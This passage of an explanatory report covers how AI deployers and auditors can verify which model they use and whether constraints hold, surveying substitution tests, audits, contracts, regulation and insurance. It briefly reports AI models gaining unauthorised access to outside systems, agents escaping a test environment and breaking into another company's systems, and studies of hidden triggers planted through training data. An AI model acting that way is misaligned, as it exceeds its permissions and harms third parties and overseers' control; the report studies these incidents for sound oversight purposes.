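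The method is weaker against a seller that substitutes another model for only some requests. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the seller had to divert at least 15% of requests for some pairs of models, and up to 55% for others, before the method reached a 95% detection rate.

The researchers then tested 28 model endpoints (the addresses at which a service answers requests) on six reseller platforms and flagged seven. One endpoint sold as Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the reference on 47.9% of questions. A flag shows that the answers don't match, and Fang and colleagues say finding the cause needs further evidence.

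### When an honest change looks like a substitution

A provider can switch the model's reasoning on or off, change its hidden instructions or adopt an official low-precision version while still serving the model it named. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six existing tests on honest services offering one openly available model in nine such configurations. Every test wrongly flagged the service as dishonest in at least one configuration, and three did so in every audit with reasoning switched off. Fang and colleagues' test did better but still flagged the service in 67.5% of audits under one reasoning setting. Fang and colleagues had tested their method on six configurations, varying only the role prompt, the randomness setting and added documents.

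When Lu and colleagues compared services with a single reference configuration, quadrupling the size of the audit raised the average false-alarm rate from 23.7% to 37.0%. These tests check whether the service behaves exactly like the reference. An honest service that uses a different setting will not, and a larger sample makes the difference easier to detect.

Loosening the test doesn't solve this, because some permitted changes altered the model's behaviour more than tampering with its weights did. CertClaim instead starts from a list of configurations the provider may use, and rejects the provider's claim only if no single one explains all the evidence. In 18 experimental settings, it caught 97% of substitutes on average at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It was weakest on blends of the genuine model with a close relative.

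Both methods need a trusted reference, which for a closed model is the provider's own endpoint. The insurance company buys directly from the provider, so it has no independent reference. It can still store the model's answers on the day it finishes its evaluation, then ask the same questions every week and compare. At $0.67 each time, this would cost about $35 a year. The comparison could reveal a change since the evaluation, but not whether the provider served the advertised model in the first place.

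A weekly test that wrongly flags 5% of unchanged models would raise two or three false alarms a year. The company should therefore respond to a flag by repeating the test, asking the provider what changed and rerunning its short set of confidentiality cases. A week without a flag doesn't rule out a small update. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, Fang and colleagues' questions did not distinguish some lightly altered models from the originals.

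### Proving which computation ran

*Verifiable inference* would replace the comparison of answers with a proof, but it needs the provider's cooperation. The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, which commits the provider to particular weights without revealing them. It then proves that a given answer came from a computation with those weights, within stated tolerances.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares the main approaches. Special hardware can certify the software it runs, which slows one type of Nvidia chip by about 20%, but providers must own suitable chips and customers must trust the manufacturer. Purely mathematical proofs don't require that trust, but existing systems need a simplified, integer-only version of the model's arithmetic that runs inefficiently on modern chips.

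Guo and colleagues reduce the overhead by requiring proofs for only a random sample of requests, chosen after the provider has answered. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and a check exposes a dishonest answer 1% of the time, each check has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, and about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching it. Their prototype slowed the service by about 1%. The method assumes that the provider can't recognise the auditor's requests, and a provider that cheated on very few requests would probably escape detection.

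*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove individual answers from a model running in its normal form, including its hidden prompt and reasoning. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), proving one answer took 450 seconds of graphics-processor time, and checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. For a model with 30 billion parameters, Song demonstrated only a partial check. With the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% would make each proof require about 6.6 times as much computation.

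The insurance company cannot demand either prototype from a large commercial provider today. If it could, the proof would show which model wrote a reply to a customer, but not whether the reply disclosed a neighbour's claim.

### The argument against black-box audits

Even when an organisation knows which model is running, it may not be able to learn enough about the model from its answers. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which only lets an auditor query a model and see its outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit.

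1. A model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Testers have to guess which ones matter, so they can miss failures that only an unusual input causes.
2. The results depend on the inputs chosen. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying fault in place.
3. Outputs reveal little about causes. A model's explanation of its own decision is often unfaithful to its actual reasoning, and training it on the failed cases may not remove the fault.
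4. Access to the internals allows stronger tests. An auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, look for a particular concept in its internal activity, or train it further to see whether suppressed abilities return.
5. Knowledge of the training data and methods helps an auditor choose tests and trace faults to their source.

Casper and colleagues conclude that audit reports should state what access the auditors had, and that closer scrutiny requires access to the model's internals and to information about how it was developed. They suggest that developers could guard against leaks of trade secrets by having auditors test the internals through a restricted interface, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises, under confidentiality agreements.

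The first premise clearly applies to the claims assistant, because even thousands of test conversations without a violation can only put a statistical limit on the violation rate in similar conversations. The fourth premise is more debatable, because how much it helps to see the model's internals depends on what the auditor wants to know.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small programs to carry out three audit tasks with varying amounts of access, data and computing power. The number of queries mattered more than access for estimating how differently a simple classifier treated two groups. For detecting whether a developer had substituted the model's response to a different input, a program given only the final yes-or-no answer did no better than guessing, however much data it had.

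The results for lie detection in four language models fell between these. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, programs given 3,000 conversations without the internals scored 0.90. With one layer of internal activity, 100 conversations were enough for 0.92, and 3,000 raised the score to 0.98. But programs with full access that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. Access to the internals therefore helped a lot, but wouldn't have let an auditor certify that a model was honest.

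### Constraints on actions

A deployer can reply that many of its claims aren't about the model. A gate that every payment passes through enforces the £500 limit whether the model works properly, is faulty or has been swapped for a cheaper one. An auditor who knew every weight in the model would learn nothing more about November's payments than the bank statement and approvals show.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives this reply some support. It acknowledges that black-box methods perform strongly and that their failure to explain causes may not be a pressing problem for short-term deployment. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) also acknowledges that black-box tests work well for definite rules, such as rejecting job applicants without a required doctorate. These tests do worse with abstract concepts such as gender, which a model may infer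 from many indirect clues.

The reply fails for the confidentiality rule for a similar reason, since indirect clues can also identify a neighbour. The company has to estimate how the model will word future messages, and that estimate is a claim about the model.

An action check also misses harm that breaks no rule. A model that favoured certain builders could send them hundreds of payments, each within the £500 limit. The check can stop a bad payment without showing why the model requested it, so the company can't tell whether a new prompt has removed the cause.

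### Hidden triggers

Some models behave normally until a particular feature, called a *trigger*, appears in their input. If one claim in a million contained the trigger, a random sample of 2,995 claims would have a 0.3% chance of including one, so the company's evaluation would almost certainly miss the abnormal behaviour.

Providers screen training data partly to prevent harmful behaviour, but two studies from late 2026 show limits to this screening. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found that data could pass a screen similar to one Anthropic uses and still make a small research model misbehave. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that data with little effect by itself could create a hidden trigger once mixed with harmless data, so checking each set of training data separately could miss the problem. The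 models behaved much as usual when the trigger was absent.

These experiments used small models and deliberately harmful data, so they don't show how often commercial models have hidden triggers. They do give a deployer less reason to rely on two statements it might otherwise trust: that the provider screened its data and that the model passed ordinary tests. Doubt remains even with full access to the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that some misbehaviour that occurs only in particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

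A trigger wouldn't get an unapproved payment past the gate, but the company can't claim that its confidentiality tests have ruled one out.

### What a contract can secure

A contract can't reveal the model's internals, but it can tell the company when its evidence has expired. Four clauses matter most.

| Clause | What it should settle | What the company gains | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
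| Pinned version | The model version, safety filters, hidden prompts, reasoning settings and numerical precision, with an end date | A stable system to which its evaluation applies | Whether the provider keeps the promise |
| Notice of changes | The number of days, and early access to the new version | Time to repeat the evaluation before the switch | Emergency changes, such as a new filter against an attack |
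| Incident notice | Which incidents count, the deadline and a duty to update the first notice | A reason to search its own logs for the same fault | Incidents that the provider hasn't found |
| Audit rights | Who may examine what, and who may edit the report | Evidence beyond the published documents | Anything outside the agreed scope |

The pinned-version clause should list more than the model's name, because a new filter or reasoning setting can change the assistant's replies even if the weights stay the same. The same list could define the permitted configurations in a test like CertClaim.

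The provider's notice period should be long enough for the company to complete its full evaluation. If the evaluation takes four weeks and the provider gives two weeks' notice, the company must either run an untested assistant for two weeks or switch it off.

A provider's first notice of an incident can be incomplete, even when the provider is looking for problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The company disclosed three in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search had missed some relevant transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A customer with only the July notice could not have discovered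 the fourth case.

The value of audit rights also depends on their terms. Goyal and colleagues describe an outside review held after OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers still control outside access to leading systems, and that access is often black-box only.

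A household insurer is unlikely to get better access than those researchers did. It may do better to ask for things that are easier for the provider to give, such as extra test queries, a test account without rate limits, and the full terms of any outside review or certificate. Goyal and colleagues found that more data can make up for limited access in some audits. For confidentiality tests, where the insurer judges the wording of replies, more conversations would probably be more useful than a brief look at the model's internals.

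### Running an open-weight model

Some developers publish their models' weights, so a deployer can download the model and run it on its own computers. This largely solves the identity problem. The deployer computes the fingerprint of the weight file, compares it with the publisher's and records it in every log entry. No provider can change or retire that copy, though the deployer must also record the software and settings it uses to run the model.

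The company can then run the stronger tests in Casper and colleagues' fourth premise. For example, it could check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes one customer's information from another's, and whether that distinction weakens before a disclosure. Few insurers employ people who can run these tests, but an outside auditor could run them without the developer's permission.

The company would still know little about how the developer made the model. It would have the weights after downloading the model, but developers usually keep the training data private, so a hidden trigger may be no easier to trace.

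If the company trains the model on old claims, it should repeat its evaluation, because a model that passed before the update may misbehave after it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes models deliberately built to pass black-box tests and then misbehave after a single harmless-looking update. It does not claim that this happens in ordinary training.

A company that runs the model itself also takes over work that the provider used to do, including safety filters, security fixes and the search for incidents. It loses the provider's stored messages as an independent record, so a separate team would have to record the traffic to and from the model.

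The hardware can be expensive. Wu and colleagues cite the deployment guide for Kimi K2, a large open-weight model, which recommends at least 16 specialised processors for long inputs. Many deployers therefore rent an open-weight model from a hosting firm, and again can't see which model is answering. Unlike customers of a closed model, however, they can have an auditor run the published weights on rented hardware for a few hours to get reference answers that the hosting firm doesn't control.

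## What regulators ask deployers to show

A deployer chooses most of its own evidence, but regulators require some of it by law. Their requirements can apply one of three tests. A *document test* checks whether a file exists, such as the insurance company's written rule that a person approves every external email with an attachment. A *process test* checks whether people or software did the work, such as whether staff reviewed requests in November. An *outcome test* checks whether the constraint held, here by matching every email that left the company to an approval. Most of the rules below apply the first two tests, which a company can pass even if it has sent a customer's medical letter to a stranger.

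### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. These are either systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, or AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties on logging, oversight and monitoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

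| High-risk system | When the duties start |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

According to the regulation, the duties were delayed because technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were late. The European Commission had wanted the duties to start only after it confirmed that standards were available. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that Parliament and the member states rejected that condition and set fixed dates. The duties will therefore start even if the standards are unfinished.

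The exception for older systems gives deployers a reason not to change them. If a company puts a system into service in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk duties may never apply to it. A new model version might count as a significant change and a reworded prompt might not, but for the purposes of evidence, either one creates a new deployment.

A household claims assistant is probably not high-risk. Compliance Kit's *FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* describes the insurance entry in Annex III as covering scoring for life and health insurance. Deployers of systems that are not high-risk have much lighter duties, such as supporting their staff's understanding of AI. The amended Act does not require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding, so a record of suitable training would do much to show compliance.

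If the insurance company started selling health insurance in Ireland and used the assistant to assess applicants' risk and propose their premiums, that use would be high-risk.

### When a deployer counts as a provider

The company might then have the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. Under the definitions that accompany artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, including for its own use. The company rents its model from another firm but built the assistant around it, so it would probably be the provider of the pricing system. A company that bought a finished pricing product would normally be only a deployer.

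A buyer can also become a provider later. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended articles, lists three ways: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. A company could do the last by accident if a manager started using a general office assistant to rank job applicants.

Becoming a provider is expensive, because the company then needs a quality management system, technical documentation and a formal assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. But the company also gains a right to information that an ordinary customer may struggle to get. When a buyer takes over the provider's role, the original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give targeted technical access for testing. A firm that supplies a model for use in someone else's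 high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will give. The amending regulation introduced fines for breaching either duty.

The first of these duties, to provide help, does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The insurance company should check the usage terms for this restriction before it builds anything.

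### What the provider has to build in

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

The provider must also supply instructions for use. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, these state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and known circumstances that could lower that accuracy or put people at risk. They also describe the human oversight measures and any changes to the system that the provider has planned. Where relevant, they explain how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. For a deployer that bought a finished product, these instructions would be more useful than a system card because they cover the whole system and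 its purpose, not only the model. However, their accuracy figures come from the provider's tests, not from the deployer's customers.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The design must enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

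These requirements cover what people are able to do, but people who can reject a system's errors may still accept them. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms were free to disregard every one. To show that overseers do catch errors, a deployer needs a test that Article 14 does not mention, such as the planted requests described in the section on approvals. The deployer also needs a drill to show that the stop button works.

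### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The right-hand column below gives a check an inspector could make for each duty, though the Act does not prescribe these checks.

| Duty of the deployer | Kind of test | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | Process | Whether the live settings match the instructions |
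| Assign overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Document and process | Whether the named person was on duty and could stop the system |
| Use relevant and representative input data, where the deployer controls it | Outcome, but only for the data | Whether the data resemble the people the system assesses |
| Monitor the system | Process | What staff did about last month's alarms |
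| Report risks and serious incidents, and suspend a system that presents a risk | Process, which a bad outcome sets off | How long passed between discovery and notice |
| Keep the logs | Document | Whether staff can retrieve a given day's log from five months ago |
| Tell people that the system helps to make decisions about them | Process | Whether a sample of applicants received the notice |

Companies often prepare the wrong evidence for these duties. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer, list the reviewer's powers, state what triggers an intervention and how problems are escalated, and record what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The article also reports that most medium-sized companies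 have a retention policy, but many cannot show that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

A deployer must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, unless other laws provide otherwise. Microsoft's 180-day retention period for logs of other companies' AI applications would fall a few days short, since any six consecutive months contain at least 181 days. The duty covers only logs "under their control". If a supplier hosts the system and keeps its logs, the deployer may have little to retain, so the contract has to give the deployer access to the logs or copies of them.

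If EU financial law already regulates an insurer's or bank's internal governance, the Act treats the monitoring duty as met when the firm complies with those governance rules. The firm keeps the AI logs with the documents that financial law requires. This avoids two sets of procedures, but the resulting evidence is less directly about the system's behaviour. An insurer could have a proper risk committee and a clear reporting line while its monitor missed most disclosures.

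### An assessment before first use

*Article 27* of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of the credit-scoring and life and health insurance systems listed in the Act. *Recital 96*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives banks and insurers as examples of the last group.

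The insurance company's assessment of its pricing system would have six parts:

- how the company will use the system in setting premiums
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, given what the provider has disclosed
- how staff will oversee the system
- what the company will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

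The company then sends the results to the national authority on a standard questionnaire, which the EU's AI Office has to develop. The company must update the assessment if any part goes out of date. The amending regulation lets it refer to, or copy from, any data protection assessment it has already written.

All six parts of the assessment are descriptions, and the company writes most of them before the system has made any decisions. The company can therefore complete the assessment with documents alone. The assessment can still help an auditor because it commits the company to a list of risks. If the company wrote in 2027 that the system might charge people with a chronic illness too much, an auditor in 2028 can request the premiums for that group.

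### Records without claims

A deployer could meet all these duties and still be unable to show whether, for example, a person approved every external email with an attachment in November. Article 12 requires automatic logs of relevant events but, for most systems, does not list the fields they must contain. AAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, also notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A log could therefore list every email without recording whether anyone approved it.

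Article 12 also doesn't specify who writes the log. The harness can be the only writer, even though the experiments on logs showed that a harness can omit or invent entries without breaking a hash chain. The article doesn't require the log to be compared with a mail gateway's records or a bank statement. The insurance company instead has to start with the claim it wants to make and choose records that could contradict it.

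Article 12 sets minimum record-keeping requirements only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The records must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identities of the people who verified the result. Article 14 adds that nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

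An auditor can check this rule directly by counting the names logged for each match that led to action. If the log is complete and lists only one name for a match, the operator broke the rule. Two names are weaker evidence that the operator followed it, because the second person may have accepted the first one's verdict without checking it, and the log may omit a match that someone acted on.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the Act already requires more than ordinary system logs when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check or decide something, and a list of inputs, outputs and tool calls does not show this. The paper proposes recording each handover of authority, each point of human review, attempts to correct a misunderstanding, and who was responsible for the final decision. It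 illustrates the scheme with an invented hiring process and a real case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about fares.

The proposed fields would help an auditor, especially with the email rule. But the paper's reading of Article 12 is an interpretation, and a regulator or court may prefer a narrower one. Article 12 refers to events relevant to risk and monitoring, which could support either reading. The European Commission's planned guidelines may narrow the range of possible readings, since the amending regulation extended them to cover the deployer's duties in Article 26.

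The same regulation also contains a rule that comes closer to an outcome test. From 2 December 2026, providers may not offer a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A provider would need test results to demonstrate that, though the law sets no figure for a sufficient reduction. Deployers break this rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making such images.

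### Two unfinished logging standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. It is meant for use with a risk management system, according to ISO/IEC's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on ISO/IEC 24970 and links it to the Act.

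According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard supplies the technical foundation, and the European standard maps its requirements to the Act so that a company that follows the European standard can benefit from a *presumption of conformity*. This means that authorities presume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption begins only once the EU has formally adopted the standard for this purpose.

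When Smith wrote in June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 was still a final draft and prEN 18229-1 was still out for comment. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) shows that the consultation, due in February 2025, began on 28 May 2026. It also lists the standard as not harmonised, so following it gives no presumption of conformity.

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. It has clauses on choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice over time, storing and protecting logs, and recording events that help a deployer monitor the system. A separate clause covers remote biometric identification. A deployer can already use these headings to ask a supplier which events it chose to log, when it last reconsidered that choice, and which of the events are meant for deployers.

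Following a logging standard would show only that a system keeps suitable records.

### A safety case from each hospital

England's health service puts more of the burden of proof on the organisation that uses the system. Its standard DCB0160 requires hospitals and other health organisations that deploy health software to argue that the product is safe where they use it, with their own staff and other software. A companion standard, DCB0129, requires manufacturers to argue that their product is safe. Both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012.

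The hospital makes this argument in a *clinical safety case*. It appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in risk management. Staff then list the ways the software could contribute to patient harm. For each hazard, a log records the possible causes, the severity and likelihood of harm, the measures that reduce the risk, and the risk that remains. In the safety case report, the hospital uses this log and other evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must update the argument when it changes the software or learns of incidents.

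DCB0160 covers AI products as health software and sets no separate acceptance threshold for them. NHS England's 2025 guidance on *ambient scribes*, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical notes, requires organisations that adopt one to comply with DCB0160.

Suppose a clinic's AI scribe could omit an allergy from a note, leading another doctor to prescribe a dangerous drug. As the main control, clinicians read each draft before saving it. The clinic compares 300 drafts with recordings and finds no missing allergies, which puts the omission rate below 1% at 95% confidence. If the scribe produces 2,000 notes a month, up to 20 could still lack an allergy. If clinicians notice 70% of these omissions, up to six a month would reach patients' records. The safety officer has to decide whether this is acceptable, and might add a control, such as copying allergies from the existing record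 without using the scribe.

The standard requires a process, and the resulting argument can be much closer to an outcome test than the EU's impact assessment is. But the standard does not oblige the clinic to sample 300 drafts. A weaker safety case might list "the clinician checks the note" as a control without giving evidence of how well clinicians check. The clinic's own officer approves the report, with no routine approval by an outside body, so its quality depends heavily on that officer's skill and independence. NHS England has had both standards under review, so an organisation should check which version applies before it starts.

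### Model risk in banks and insurers

In 2011, long before today's chatbots, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on *model risk*, the danger of losses from models that are wrong or misused. Under this guidance, known as SR 11-7, a bank keeps an inventory of its models, and people who did not build a model challenge its design and assumptions. The bank also monitors each model and compares its predictions with what happened, a step called outcomes analysis.

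Outcomes analysis checks a model against what actually happened. It suits a model that predicts loan defaults, because after two years the bank knows who defaulted. It works less well for the claims assistant's confidentiality rule, because no later event reveals whether the assistant disclosed confidential information.

In April 2026, US banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank therefore can't cite the new guidance as the standard its language-model agent has met. The bank still has a general duty to manage risk, and the agencies' 2023 guidance on outside suppliers remains in place. That guidance covers checks before signing, contract terms and monitoring afterwards. Under it, a bank that hands work to a supplier is still responsible for making sure the work is done safely and legally.

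Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions explicitly includes models that use AI in its Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and to models from outside suppliers. An institution has to identify its models, rate their risk, have someone independent review them, and monitor them until it retires them, doing more for riskier models.

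That a rented model is hard to see inside is no reason for a Canadian insurer to leave it out of the inventory. The insurer can still answer for the parts it can test, which are its own evaluation, gates and monitoring. E-23 mainly tests process, so a supervisor could find the inventory complete and the reviews on time without knowing whether the assistant had disclosed anything. But supervisors can ask further questions, and an insurer that has matched its payments to its approvals can answer them better than one that has only a policy.

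### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. Since July 2023, these employers have needed an independent bias audit of the tool from the past year. They must publish a summary of the audit, including numerical results, and notify candidates who live in the city.

The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

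The law requires employers to disclose an impact ratio, which measures an outcome, but sets no minimum for it. An employer that published a ratio of 0.3 would satisfy the audit rule, although it might then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers that posted neither may have broken the law, or they may have had no tool that the law covers. The city's rules apply only if a tool's output largely determines the decision, and the employer makes that judgement itself. An outsider can't tell which explanation is true, so in Zhao's terms the claim that these employers complied is undecidable. The missing record is a list of which employers use which tools.

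Enforcement has not filled the gap. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but candidates can rarely tell that a tool rejected them. The city's helpline also sent 75% of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the wrong place.

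A regulator could avoid part of this problem by requiring every employer above a certain size to state whether it uses such a tool. Inspectors could then check these statements against invoices and software records to find false ones.

### What US state laws offer a deployer

The newest US state laws on advanced AI apply to large model developers, not to the organisations that deploy the models, such as insurers and hospitals. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California has required published frameworks since January 2026 and allows 15 days for incident reports. A similar Illinois law also starts in 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises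 the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

These laws give deployers some public documents about their suppliers, backed by legal penalties. The insurance company could cite a provider's framework when it explains its choice of model, and compare later versions. But the laws mainly address catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons. If a model revealed one customer's claim to another, that would not count as a critical safety incident under them. Incident reports also go to state authorities, so the company still needs the incident clause in its own contract.

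Colorado's 2024 AI law required deployers using AI for important decisions, including decisions about insurance, to run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact. It also offered a legal defence to companies that found and corrected a violation while following a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The state delayed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new law replaces the programme and impact assessments with notices, explanations of adverse decisions and a chance of human review. Because the rules have changed repeatedly, deployers should read the text in force before relying on any summary.

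Texas rewards documented risk management. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red-team testing. It also has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

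To use the defence, the company must have looked for violations and found the one in question. Having a framework on paper is not enough. This gives the company a reason to run a red-team exercise it might otherwise avoid for fear of what the report would contain. The defence is of little benefit for the claims assistant, because the Texas law does not ban accidental disclosure to a neighbour. A dated report of the discovery, the fix and the retest would still be the evidence to keep, because it shows when the company learned of the fault and what it did next.

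## What insurers ask for and what certificates show

A regulator can judge a company by its own records, but an insurer that covers thousands of companies needs to know how often they will claim and how much the claims will cost. The insurer can accept customers that sometimes break their own constraints, as long as the losses are predictable and the premiums cover them.

The insurance company in the example sells household cover and buys cover for its own mistakes from another insurer. That insurer's *underwriter*, who decides which risks to accept and what to charge, could estimate the yearly cost of disclosures by multiplying four numbers. The values here are invented.

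| Number | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a year | 50,000 | The company's logs |
| Share with a disclosure | 0.1% | The company's evaluation |
| Share of disclosures that lead to a claim | 2% | Past claims |
| Average cost of a claim | £15,000 | Past claims |

These values give 50 disclosures, one claim and a cost of £15,000 a year. If a fifth of disclosures led to a claim, the cost would be £150,000. The company can estimate the disclosure rate more precisely by running more tests, but no test will show how many neighbours would sue.

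### Why loss rates barely exist

In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li imagines an agent similar to the claims assistant that misreads a claims adjuster's shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. Li considers the risk from such agents hard to price because they leave a thin audit trail and behave differently from run to run.

Past claims would help, but insurers have few and can't collect them fast enough. Suppose 2% of insured deployers claim each year. To estimate that rate to within a quarter of its true value, at 95% confidence, an insurer needs about 61 claims, or some 3,000 years of cover added up across its customers. An insurer with 1,000 customers would need three years to collect them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of the tasks agents can finish alone doubles roughly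 every four months, which would mean nine doublings in that time. Most of the claims would concern systems no longer in use. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though that report's other contributors include people from the insurer QBE, the broker Aon and several universities.

Many customers may also make claims at the same time if they rely on the same model. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for over 80% of deployments. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 2% chance of a £200,000 claim each year, the insurer pays about 20 claims a year, or £4 million, and very rarely more than 33. If instead all 1,000 use the same model, and each year there is a 2% chance that a faulty update causes a claim at every one of them, the average is still £4 million a year, but in a bad year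 the insurer owes £200 million.

### From silent cover to exclusions

Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered AI losses because nothing in their wording excluded them. Lawyers call this *silent AI*. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it with "silent cyber" 20 years ago, when insurers realised that standard policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. Insurers then added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies.

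In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The office is unrelated to the international standards body ISO. The exclusions apply to *commercial general liability* policies, which cover a business when somebody sues it over an injury, damaged property or certain other harms. Verisk described three of the exclusions for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

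| Form | Cover it removes, where the harm arises out of generative AI | If a US customer sued over a disclosure to a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Excluded |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | Excluded |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work | No effect |

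"Personal and advertising injury" includes libel and some invasions of privacy. The forms define generative AI as a learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big I, an association of US insurance agents. The claims assistant fits that definition. But none of the forms would affect a £5,200 payment by the assistant to a fraudster, because a general liability policy wouldn't replace the company's own money anyway.

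Some insurers have written broader exclusions. Berkley's, for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of other people's money, excludes claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. According to Insurance Journal, it also excludes claims about the customer's own AI policies and procedures. A lawsuit alleging that the customer had supervised its AI assistant badly would therefore not be covered.

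### How far the exclusions have spread

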